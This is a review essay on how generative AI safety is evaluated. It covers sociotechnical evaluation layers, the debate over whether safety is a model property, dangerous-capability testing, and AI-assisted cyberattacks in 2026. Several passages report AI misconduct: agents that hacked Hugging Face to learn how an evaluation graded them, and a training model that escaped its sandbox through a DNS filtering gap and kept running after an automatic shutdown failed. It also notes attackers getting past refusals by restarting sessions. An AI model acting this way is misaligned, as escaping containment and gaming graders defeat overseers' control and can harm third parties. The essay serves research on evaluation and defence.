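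They then coded each evaluation by the type of output it tested, by layer, and by the kind of harm it addressed. Their six kinds were representation and toxicity; misinformation; leaks of private or hazardous information; malicious use; harm to human autonomy and integrity; and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The results pointed to three gaps:

- **Coverage.** Some harms had few evaluations or none, and even the popular subjects had narrow coverage. Of 83 evaluations of representation harms, 17 percent dealt with associations between occupations and two genders.
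- **Context.** Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare.
- **Type of output.** Three-quarters of all evaluations tested text. Only four tested audio, and none tested video.

The best-known figures concern the context gap. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), DeepMind's blog post about the paper, puts 85.6 percent of the evaluations at the capability layer, 9.1 percent at the human interaction layer and 5.3 percent at the systemic impact layer.

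Much of the same team repeated the count more carefully in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and policy organizations' websites for work published between January 2018 and December 15, 2023. They also read the technical documentation of major models, followed citations and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations, all in English, with the same three gaps. As before, four evaluations covered audio and none covered video.

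Their article, however, charts the layers separately for each kind of harm, and its text gives no overall percentages. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that less than 6 percent of evaluations accounted for human interaction and less than 10 percent considered broader context. The blog gives roughly the reverse, with 9.1 percent for human interaction and 5.3 percent for broader context. Either somebody swapped the figures, or the order changed in the larger collection. Such a change is possible because, in a collection of 200, the difference between 9.1 and 5.3 percent is only about eight evaluations.

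In both versions, the main result is that roughly six in seven published evaluations covered only the AI system. It is uncertain which of the two outer layers had fewer evaluations, so the difference between them is not a sound basis for an argument.

### Does scarcity mean neglect?

The survey shows that published evaluations of users and society were scarce in 2023. Calling this neglect is a stronger claim, because it implies that researchers should have done more. Rauh and colleagues point out that the number of evaluations cannot show whether a risk is well covered, but that a complete absence leaves evaluators with no ready-made test. The lack of tests for video is therefore good evidence of a gap, and stronger evidence than a low percentage would be.

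Percentages are harder to interpret because the survey counts publications, not effort. A benchmark that a small team assembled in a month counts the same as a field experiment that took two years. The survey also doesn't count repeated runs. A company may run the same benchmark on every version of its models, while a user study usually covers one product. The split could be more even or more lopsided if it were measured in money or hours of work. Rauh and colleagues also did not check the quality of the evaluations they collected, so a poor test counts as much as a good one.

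The imbalance may not be specific to safety research. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9 percent of papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, two leading AI conferences, involved human data between 2021 and 2023. This is close to the blog's 9.1 percent for human interaction, although "human data" is a broader category that may include people who only rated outputs. Safety researchers may have shared the habits of machine learning as a whole. If so, hiring people who know how to run other kinds of study, as Rauh and her co-authors recommend, would be a better remedy than urging safety researchers to care more about context.

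The inclusion rules also lowered the count for the outer layers. When the first survey closed, ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, so nobody could have followed its users for several years or measured its long-term effect on employment. The rules excluded decades of research on automation, persuasion and misinformation unless someone had applied the methods to generative AI. Companies often employ staff to test products with users but seldom publish the results. By contrast, the 2024 search explicitly included the documentation that companies issue with new models, which consists mainly of capability tests.

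Finally, the percentages are hard to interpret without some idea of what they should be. There is no reason to want a third of all evaluations at each layer, because risks differ in where they can be detected. Checking a model's outputs reveals most of what matters about leaks of credit card numbers, but emotional dependence on a chatbot shows up only in the people who use it. Researchers already account for this to some extent. In the 2024 survey, evaluations at the outer layers were more common for socioeconomic harm and threats to autonomy than for other risks.

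A low share of human studies could be compatible with good practice. Ibrahim and her co-authors note that once an experiment has linked a model's behavior to an effect on people, evaluators can test for that behavior cheaply and without participants. A field that did this well would publish many more static tests than experiments. A more useful survey would record, for each risk, whether at least one sound study exists at every layer where the harm could arise, and whether the static tests have been checked against such a study.

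The figures are also three years old. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has since mapped the evaluations that developers and outside parties carry out.

### Who should run which tests

Weidinger and colleagues give primary responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to evaluate it. A model's developer should make sure that someone has tested its capabilities. The company that builds an application should evaluate human interaction, since it knows the product and can see how customers use it. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders should take the lead on systemic impact, because they know particular fields such as public health or finance and can monitor effects for longer.

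These assignments overlap. Outside auditors should also test capabilities, and public authorities may need to examine applications in high-stakes settings. The same company often develops both the model and the application, and then it has both duties.

The division is practical, but the bodies responsible for evaluating systemic impact often lack the data they need, because records of how people use AI products belong to the companies. Weidinger and her co-authors recognize that these records put application developers in a key position to study systemic impact, but their framework does not require companies to share the records. It also leaves model developers primarily responsible for the layer they already test most.

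Some safety researchers would leave out the outermost layer. *Risk of What* supports widening AI safety beyond physical harm to include psychological harm, but it opposes adding systemic harms as such. It argues that safety engineers would then have to guard against a huge range of undesirable outcomes, which their methods for identifying and analyzing risks could not handle. DeepMind's division of labor answers part of this objection, since economists and public health researchers would do much of the systemic work, but somebody would still have to decide which social changes count as safety problems.

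### The limits the authors admit

The main practical limit is what Weidinger and colleagues call a "realism trade-off". A developer can run an automated benchmark repeatedly during training and compare the results across models, but the benchmark leaves out most of what happens in use. Researchers who spend months observing a hospital ward see how nurses use a system, though their study costs much more and its findings may not apply to other hospitals. Weidinger and her co-authors recommend combining methods. This helps but doesn't remove the trade-off, because a company that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for a year-long study of each one.

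Timing creates a similar problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early in development, a company can still change a great deal but knows little about the effects, and by the time it knows more, changes are harder to make. Software eases the dilemma somewhat because companies can update it after release.

Frequent testing makes a score a worse measure of safety, because developers who see it every week start working to improve it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Weidinger and her co-authors therefore want different people to run the tests that guide development and the tests that assure the public, and they want the tests that assure the public kept secret from developers.

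For general-purpose models, evaluators also have to choose which contexts to test. The DeepMind team suggests inventing plausible uses, starting with the most dangerous, and following a user through each step by step. Evaluators would still have to monitor real use afterwards, since people often use products in ways nobody planned.

The acceptable rate of factual errors is higher in a tool for writing fiction than in a news service. Some measurements also carry risks. To find out whether a system works equally well for people of different sexual orientations, for example, evaluators may have to collect information that could endanger the participants. For these reasons, Weidinger and her co-authors do not expect evaluation to make AI safe by itself. They want companies to be prepared to delay a release or suspend a product because of the results.

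### From a map to a science of evaluation

In March 2025, Weidinger published another paper on evaluation with a wider group of co-authors. Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, was joint lead author, and others came from Microsoft, Hugging Face, Stanford, MIT and Anthropic. The 2023 framework set out what evaluators should look at, while the 2025 paper is more about how they could tell whether their tests are any good. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues draw three lessons from other industries: tests should track real-world performance, evaluators should keep refining them, and somebody has to pay for lasting institutions to run them.

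Medicine provides their clearest example of the first lesson. Trials before approval cannot reveal every side effect, so doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems afterwards. Reports to an American database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Health authorities issued a warning and adjusted the dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Reports can also improve later trials. After a database of medical device failures showed problems linked to race, American officials issued guidance on recruiting more representative trial participants.

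The same process could improve tests of AI models. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model writes working code, but monitoring after release shows that programmers often misunderstand and misapply it. Evaluators could then add a test of how easy the code is to read. This would still be a capability test, but they would have chosen it based on evidence from real users. In the 2023 framework, evaluators could work at the three layers side by side, while in the 2025 proposal they also use results from one layer to correct their tests at another.

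Refining safety evaluations can change what counts as safe as well as how safety is measured. For example, carmakers and regulators first blamed drivers for accidents and responded with licenses and laws against drunk driving. Later they asked how well a car protected its occupants in a crash, and European regulators eventually considered the safety of pedestrians and cyclists too.

On institutions, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues point to the American agencies that test food, drugs and vehicles. They also show that even model-level testing has become expensive. In 2022, Stanford researchers ran a broad collection of benchmarks called HELM on 30 models. They paid $38,000 in fees to use commercial models, even though Anthropic and Microsoft waived their charges, and needed 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips for the open ones. Older language benchmarks could run on a laptop in a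 few hours. Studies with human participants would add to the cost.

Since nobody can evaluate every use, the 2025 paper suggests starting with high-risk fields, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable groups. Many people already use AI in these settings, and evaluators can collect reports of harm there. The list does not include weapons or cyberattacks, the main concern of dangerous-capability evaluations.

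The comparison with medicine is weakest for those threats. Weidinger, Raji and their co-authors acknowledge that regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, whereas developers deliberately leave open what a general-purpose model is for. Reporting systems also depend on harms that are frequent enough, and individually small enough, for people to learn from them. If a database reveals that a chatbot gives bad advice about medication, the chatbot's developer can correct the fault. An attack with an engineered virus might enter the database only once, after the damage was done, so evaluators of that threat have to rely on evidence gathered beforehand.

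## The argument that misuse cannot be judged from the model alone

Attackers are a particular problem for model-level testing because they can hide their purpose from the model. In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, built a general argument on this point in *AI safety is not a model property*. They claimed that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about AI safety by examining a model alone, because the answers depend largely on the deployment context. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

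### What the model cannot see

Their first example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email might warn that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Colleagues send each other emails like this every day. The harmful part is the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. To make a model refuse these requests, developers would have to make it refuse to write any emails, which would rule out marketing and many other honest uses.

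Individual requests to a model may not reveal that someone is building a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet. They say the hard parts are obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the weapon. A model might help with these steps, but most of the attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. To rule out helping an attacker, the model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Whether information is the main obstacle is an empirical question, and researchers have since run trials of how much models help people with laboratory biology.

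The third example is disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could use even a model that never wrote anything false, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading framing afterwards.

The argument is strongest for phishing, where the request does not reveal the user's purpose. It is weaker for biology, because a series of questions can reveal a purpose that no single question does.

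A simple rule shows what a developer has to weigh. Suppose the developer is deciding whether a model should refuse a certain type of request. Let p be the share of those requests that come from people who intend harm, H the harm that refusing one of those people prevents, and B the benefit lost by refusing one honest person. Refusing is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

For ordinary emails, p is tiny, and H is small because a phisher can write the email without a model. Nothing available to the model distinguishes the phisher from the marketer, so the developer has to treat them alike. Even when p is small, though, refusal is better under the rule if H is large enough. If one request in 10,000 came from an attacker, refusing would be worthwhile if the harm prevented by refusing the attacker were more than 9,999 times the benefit lost by refusing one honest user. That is conceivable for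 a weapon that could kill thousands of people. However, H includes only the harm that the refusal prevents, which is small if the attacker can easily get the answer elsewhere.

### Exceptions and scope

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorized.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the subject consented. It can avoid making such images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a worthwhile trade-off, and many developers have made it. Refusing all emails would be harder to justify, because B in the rule is much smaller for intimate images than for emails.

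The correction weakens the claim in the essay's title more than they acknowledge. The model lacks the crucial fact in this case too, yet they agree that restricting the model makes sense. Without that context, a refusal will affect honest users, but the developer still has to decide whether the protection is worth turning them away.

The essay is also narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, including harmless-looking requests from students cheating on their homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They say it makes sense to study models when the concern is people relying on flawed legal or medical advice, and they mention an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers to questions about elections.

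The argument is more of a problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. Testing whether a model refuses to write phishing emails reveals little about the danger, because a real attacker can ask for an email without saying it is for phishing. Dangerous-capability evaluations largely avoid this objection, since the evaluators assume a malicious user and ask what the model could do for that person.

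### What they would change

Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in red teaming. The first of their four recommendations is to put the main defenses against misuse where attackers use a model's output. The best defenses against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They would also change the purpose of red teaming. Since someone can always misuse a model, testers should stop asking whether misuse is possible and find out what the newest models allow attackers to do, so that defenders can prepare. For example, an AI system might become able to research a target on social media, write the phishing email, take over an account, steal data and hide the traces. Defenders would need early warning of that, and testers might have to build better attack tools to provide it.

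Developers have little reason to build such tools. If a company finds that its model gives out dangerous information, it can train the model not to. But if it builds a powerful hacking tool and finds that its model makes the tool work, it may have no remedy and would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside organizations to lead the testing, though they warn that these organizations have their own interests. OpenAI's later report that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold shows that a developer will sometimes publish an unwelcome finding, but not how often developers avoid looking for one.

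### Marginal risk

Their remaining recommendation is to assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technology allow. To calculate it, an assessor estimates how much harm attackers could do with the new model and subtracts how much they can do now, given existing defenses.

Narayanan and Kapoor had recently worked with a large group of researchers to apply this method to open models. In 2024 they reported that the marginal risk was low for automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for security flaws, but substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

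*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explains part of the reasoning on vulnerability detection. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, tools that feed a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers find flaws at a scale people cannot match, and defenders have used them to protect their own systems. Someone who appears in a fake intimate image has no comparable way to fix the problem, because the harm begins when another person makes or shares the picture.

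The judgment about vulnerability detection dates from 2024. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the American research institute CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos also combined several flaws into working attacks, which a fuzzer does not do. Mythos is not an open model, so its abilities do not directly refute the 2024 judgment, but they make that judgment a poor guide to what open models will add as they catch up.

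The baseline for measuring marginal risk also changes as new models are released. OpenAI, for example, compared gpt-oss-120b with other open models. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5 percent, each increase would look minor, but together they would raise it by 63 percent. An assessor who compared each model only with the latest alternatives would miss the total increase.

### O'Keefe's reply

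Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property", a post on the blog *Jural Networks*. O'Keefe thought they made several important points but objected to their general rule. The post argued that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the AI system or the deployment context. Choosing between them takes skill and care, and O'Keefe considered blanket statements ruling out either approach unhelpful.

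Narayanan and Kapoor agree with O'Keefe more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse some requests, and O'Keefe accepts that some defenses belong elsewhere. But Narayanan and Kapoor presume that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, with a few exceptions. O'Keefe would choose the best place to intervene case by case, without that presumption.

They also mean different things by a "model property". Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether changes to a model can make it safe, while O'Keefe asks whether such changes can improve safety. The answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second. In the biology example, Narayanan and Kapoor set a demanding standard, which is to be sure that the model could not assist a terrorist. A developer might reasonably settle for making the model's help harder to get.

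Two weeks later, O'Keefe published a second post, "Widespread access to defense-dominant technologies can still increase risk". A technology is defense-dominant if it helps defenders more than attackers. The title challenges a belief that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the cybersecurity community, that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. Suppose a tool for finding software flaws helps most companies secure their software. A hospital that never uses the tool may still be in more danger, because attackers can use it to find the hospital's flaws more easily.

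### From refusals to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe an attack on a company's employee as a chain of tasks, such as reading social media profiles, choosing a target and writing an email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, which is set out in the attacker's own code, and the model has no access to that code.

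Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving a model enough context to judge users' intentions would require extensive access to their personal information. This would break the basic computer security principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs, and would create new opportunities for theft. They accept that training models to refuse harmful requests has reduced harmful and biased output and can hinder casual attackers.

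Records of real misuse suggest that models, or the companies that run them, often have more evidence of misuse than the phishing example implies. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 percent had used AI to create attack tools such as malware, and a request for malware is far more revealing than a request for an email. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that the most dangerous actors were distinguished by the techniques they asked for, not the platform they used. But Anthropic expects these requests to become less revealing as more attackers build software that links the stages of an attack together, much as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The figures also cover only people Anthropic caught,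 so they probably underrepresent those whose requests looked innocent.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this in 2024, arguing that a company can review an account's whole history after the fact more easily than a model can judge each request as it arrives. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and investigators may also have evidence from an actual attack. Companies can also vary access by user, as Anthropic has done by releasing one model under two sets of safeguards. Both methods add context from outside the model, but neither works once someone downloads a model and runs it privately.

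In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which would restrict who can release or use advanced models to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. They argue that such restrictions would gain at most a few months before open models caught up, and that making them last longer would require ever more government control. For biological threats, they prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, measures that would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

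Kapoor and Narayanan also make several concessions in the essay. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organizations take time to adopt it, but recognize that attackers don't have to wait for this. They write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also allow that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. This position is much closer to O'Keefe's than the title of the 2024 essay was.

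Critics are not convinced that defenses outside the model are enough. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes the thesis that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. The phishing argument also depends on a person concealing the purpose of a task, so it does not explain recent incidents in which no malicious user hid anything. For example, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that stronger cybersecurity would also protect people from AI that acts against its developer's intentions.

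### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

A recent rise in cyberattacks provides some evidence on whether defenses belong outside the model. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers used software originally designed for testing defenses. The software lets a model quickly search everything a target has connected to the internet and try to exploit the weaknesses it finds. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

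Some attackers gave the models very little guidance. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. After 90 minutes, it had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert commands into a database. Loui also said that the safeguards of older open models, such as DeepSeek's, were easy to overcome. If a model refused, the attacker could start a new session and try again.

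Much of this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since the danger came from models combined with other software and refusals were a weak obstacle. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

But attackers can still exploit a preventable weakness if nobody fixes it. If they try 1,000 organizations a month and 5 percent have left a known flaw open, they will break into 50. If AI lets them try 10,000, they will break into 500, although each break-in is as preventable as before. The NCSC described a change of this kind, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It said the tools gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what they typically had, but contributed to "an uplift in capability". The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little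 to run at scale. An estimate of marginal risk that considered only new kinds of attack would have missed this uplift.

The organizations that most need better defenses often cannot afford them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that at least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, AI has done more to find flaws than to fix them.

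In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favor. However, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The rise in attacks does not show that protections in the model are useless either, because the NCSC had no comparison with what would have happened if the leading companies' models had no safeguards. Some attackers also used illegal resellers, which suggests that restrictions on access inconvenience them at least somewhat.

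A week later, the NCSC published a more worrying result from a model-level test. The AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had the models attack the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

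The network had no security staff to notice and respond to an attack, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The result therefore does not show that these models could reliably break into a well-defended company, but it suggests that good practice may protect less against the newest models than it did against the attacks earlier in the autumn.

The NCSC used the test as an early warning, as Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended in 2024. It expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. It told organizations to disconnect whatever does not need the internet and to fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days.

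Rapid fixes can cause new problems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* (2026) tentatively attributes a series of technology outages in November to efforts to fix flaws that AI had found, while Johnson describes these efforts as only part of the apparent cause. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that defenses outside the model would place a great burden on the rest of society. They thought AI developers had a moral duty to bear some of it, but that there was no legal way to make them do so.

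## The case for testing the model itself

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the main argument for testing models directly, five months before DeepMind's sociotechnical paper. Shevlane and colleagues, who came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could be a threat even in a setting that looks harmless. Lawmakers were already sorting AI applications by how risky the setting was. The group accepted that context matters, but wanted tools for judging the model as well as the setting.

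By "extreme" they mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order, such as a war between states. They say such harm requires a model with dangerous abilities, plus either someone who misuses them or a model that applies them harmfully on its own. The dangerous abilities they list include hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and spreading to other computers. They suggest a rule that deliberately leaves out the deployment context: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming the worst about its users or its own conduct.

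### What a missing ability rules out

The strongest reason for leaving context out is the rule-out argument, the inference that a model cannot cause a given harm because it lacks an ability the harm requires. For a model m and an ability A, it runs:

1. In any deployment context, m can contribute to the harm only if m has A.
2. m does not have A.
3. So there is no context in which m contributes to the harm.

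If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true, even in contexts that nobody has thought of, including products that do not exist yet. This particular harm is then zero in every context, even if the amount of harm in general depends on the model and its context together, as the system safety engineers hold. A study of users cannot give the same assurance, because it covers only the people and settings studied.

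The argument does not work in reverse, because a model can have the ability without anyone coming to harm. A model that can find unknown flaws in software might only ever find them for the companies that wrote it. To assess whether harm is likely, evaluators also have to look at who will use the model and what obstacles an attacker would face.

Britain's AI Security Institute chooses its tests along these lines. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* says its staff plan to identify which abilities needed for a serious cyberattack are most likely to be bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the best candidate for A because an attack cannot go ahead without it.

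Choosing which ability to test for still takes knowledge of the world outside the model. Shevlane and colleagues point out that an ability the model lacks can sometimes come from the user, hired workers or another AI system. A model that cannot explain why an experiment failed is no help to a novice who is stuck there, but it might help an experienced biologist with something else. Showing that a model lacks one ability therefore rules out only one route to harm, and evaluators need a list of routes. Shevlane and colleagues admit that nobody can anticipate all of them, especially for a very capable model that may find strategies of its own.

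### Added risk as a product

When a model does have the ability, the risk it adds depends on several things at once. For attackers who are missing one step, a simple estimate of the additional successful attacks per year is:

added attacks = N × s × q × d

- N is the number of attempts per year.
- s is the chance that the model supplies the missing step to an attacker who could not have got it elsewhere.
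- q is the chance that the attacker succeeds at all the other steps.
- d is the chance that defenses fail to stop the attack.

The figures below are invented and do not describe any real threat.

| Situation | N | s | q | d | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 200 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The model occasionally supplies the step | 200 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
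| The model often supplies the step | 200 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Same model, stronger defenses | 200 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Same model, ten times as many attempts | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 |

A model-level test provides evidence mainly about s. If s is zero, the product is zero, which is the rule-out argument again. In the last three rows, the model is equally capable, but the estimate ranges from one attack in ten years to ten a year.

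The value of q is probably low for the worst harms. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause harm on this scale often fail. A developer could therefore reasonably argue that a model with a worrying score adds little risk, but the argument would rest on evidence about terrorists, not about the model.

The formula oversimplifies by treating the factors as independent. A model that finds a flaw in a company's software may also write the code to exploit it and help the attacker avoid detection. If a new model doubled s, q and d, the risk would rise eightfold, but a test of flaw-finding alone would show only the doubling of s. A cheap model can also raise N, as the attacks of autumn 2026 suggest.

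The rule-out argument can no longer be made about cyberattacks for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names as the first model the company placed at its "Critical" level. The argument may still hold for the same model in another field, since each ability needs its own test.

### A component without a context

Safety engineers normally assess a product in the setting where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

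Work on general-purpose models is mostly "upstream", meaning it deals with what a model can do before anyone has chosen an application. AI companies aren't simply ignoring established practice by working this way, since carmakers have a standard that allows engineers to analyze a part without knowing the vehicle it will go into. One of the three authors advised on such an analysis for an electric motor. A car might have one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Analyzing every arrangement was harder than analyzing an actual design.

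A motor has only a handful of possible arrangements, far fewer than the uses of a general-purpose model. Before release, an evaluator can therefore either test for properties that would matter in many settings or test some settings and leave others untested. Dangerous-capability evaluations take the first approach. Some people also download a model and use it directly, with no company in between to do a downstream analysis. In those cases, the upstream tests may be the only safety tests anyone has run.

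McDermid and colleagues don't think this makes upstream tests sufficient. One ability Google DeepMind watches for is acquiring resources to run more copies of a model. The extra copies could do harm, but they could also draw cats or look for signs of cancer, and McDermid and colleagues hold that nobody can assess the benefit or risk without knowing the application. They make a similar point about failure rates. Engineers often aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards may have success rates in the tens of percent. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what a successful attempt would let someone do.

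They propose connecting the two kinds of analysis in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers would contribute what they had learned about a model's abilities and ways of failing. Whoever built a product from the model would then ask how those failures could cause harm in that product. For example, models often do worse in conditions that differ from their training data. A team adapting a model to drive cars in several countries would have to ask specific questions about that weakness, such as whether road signs that look the same in France and Germany also mean the same thing. McDermid and colleagues leave the method for making this connection to further research.

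### Acting before release

A company can finish model-level tests before it releases the model. Shevlane and colleagues would start even earlier, by testing smaller models to forecast what a planned model will be able to do. They would repeat the tests during training, and delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough. Weidinger and colleagues also want work at all three of their layers to begin before release, but a company cannot observe how the public uses a model until after release.

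Tests on smaller models may give no warning of abilities that appear only in larger ones. For this reason, Shevlane and colleagues recommend releasing a model gradually, as evidence of its safety accumulates, and continuing to test it afterwards. They expect users to find applications and ways of prompting that the developer missed, so their proposal includes monitoring the model in real use, much as the sociotechnical critics recommend.

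Timing matters most for models that people can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, it cannot retrieve the copies, and protections that depend on the company do little. The decision to publish therefore has to rest largely on what anyone could do with the model.

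Theft of the weights would have much the same effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures to secure weights in eleven companies' policies and thresholds for dangerous abilities in nine. McDermid and colleagues compare stolen weights to a jet engine that breaks apart in flight, whose fragments can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Engineers examine such events separately because one failure can have far-reaching effects. To decide how much to spend on guarding a model, a company also needs to know how dangerous it is, even before it has any customers.

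Another reason to test the model is that its developer controls it. Thousands of businesses may build on one model, and no regulator could inspect every product, but usually one company trained the model. Some laws already place duties on developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet its duties under California's law on advanced models and the European Union's AI Act. Both laws define the systems they cover partly by the model, and OpenAI's risk assessments sometimes extend to models that only its own staff use.

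A correction to the model can also reach every product that uses it, and so can a fault. McDermid and colleagues warn of "common mode" failures, in which several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. If a company uses one copy of a model to answer customers and another to check the answers, both may make the same mistake. Someone who tested each product separately might treat the errors as unrelated, while a test of the shared model could find the cause.

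The developer's control over the model is a good reason to make the developer responsible for testing, but it is not evidence that harm mostly originates in the model. A company may find it easiest to change the model even where a better product design, or a rule about who can use it, would prevent more harm. This is why O'Keefe wanted to decide case by case where to intervene.

### Danger inside the laboratory

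Most of the dispute concerns what happens after people start using a model. But a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Shevlane and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, suggesting that companies might need to test models before their own engineers used them to write code, in case a model inserted hidden weaknesses.

By 2026 there was a real example of this concern. On September 20, an OpenAI research model was practicing a search task during training and was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but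 the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for more than two hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI reported that it had since removed live internet access from its most advanced training. It also described a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The document divides OpenAI's precautions into those for research, for use by its own staff and for public release, so the first two stages come before any customer is involved.

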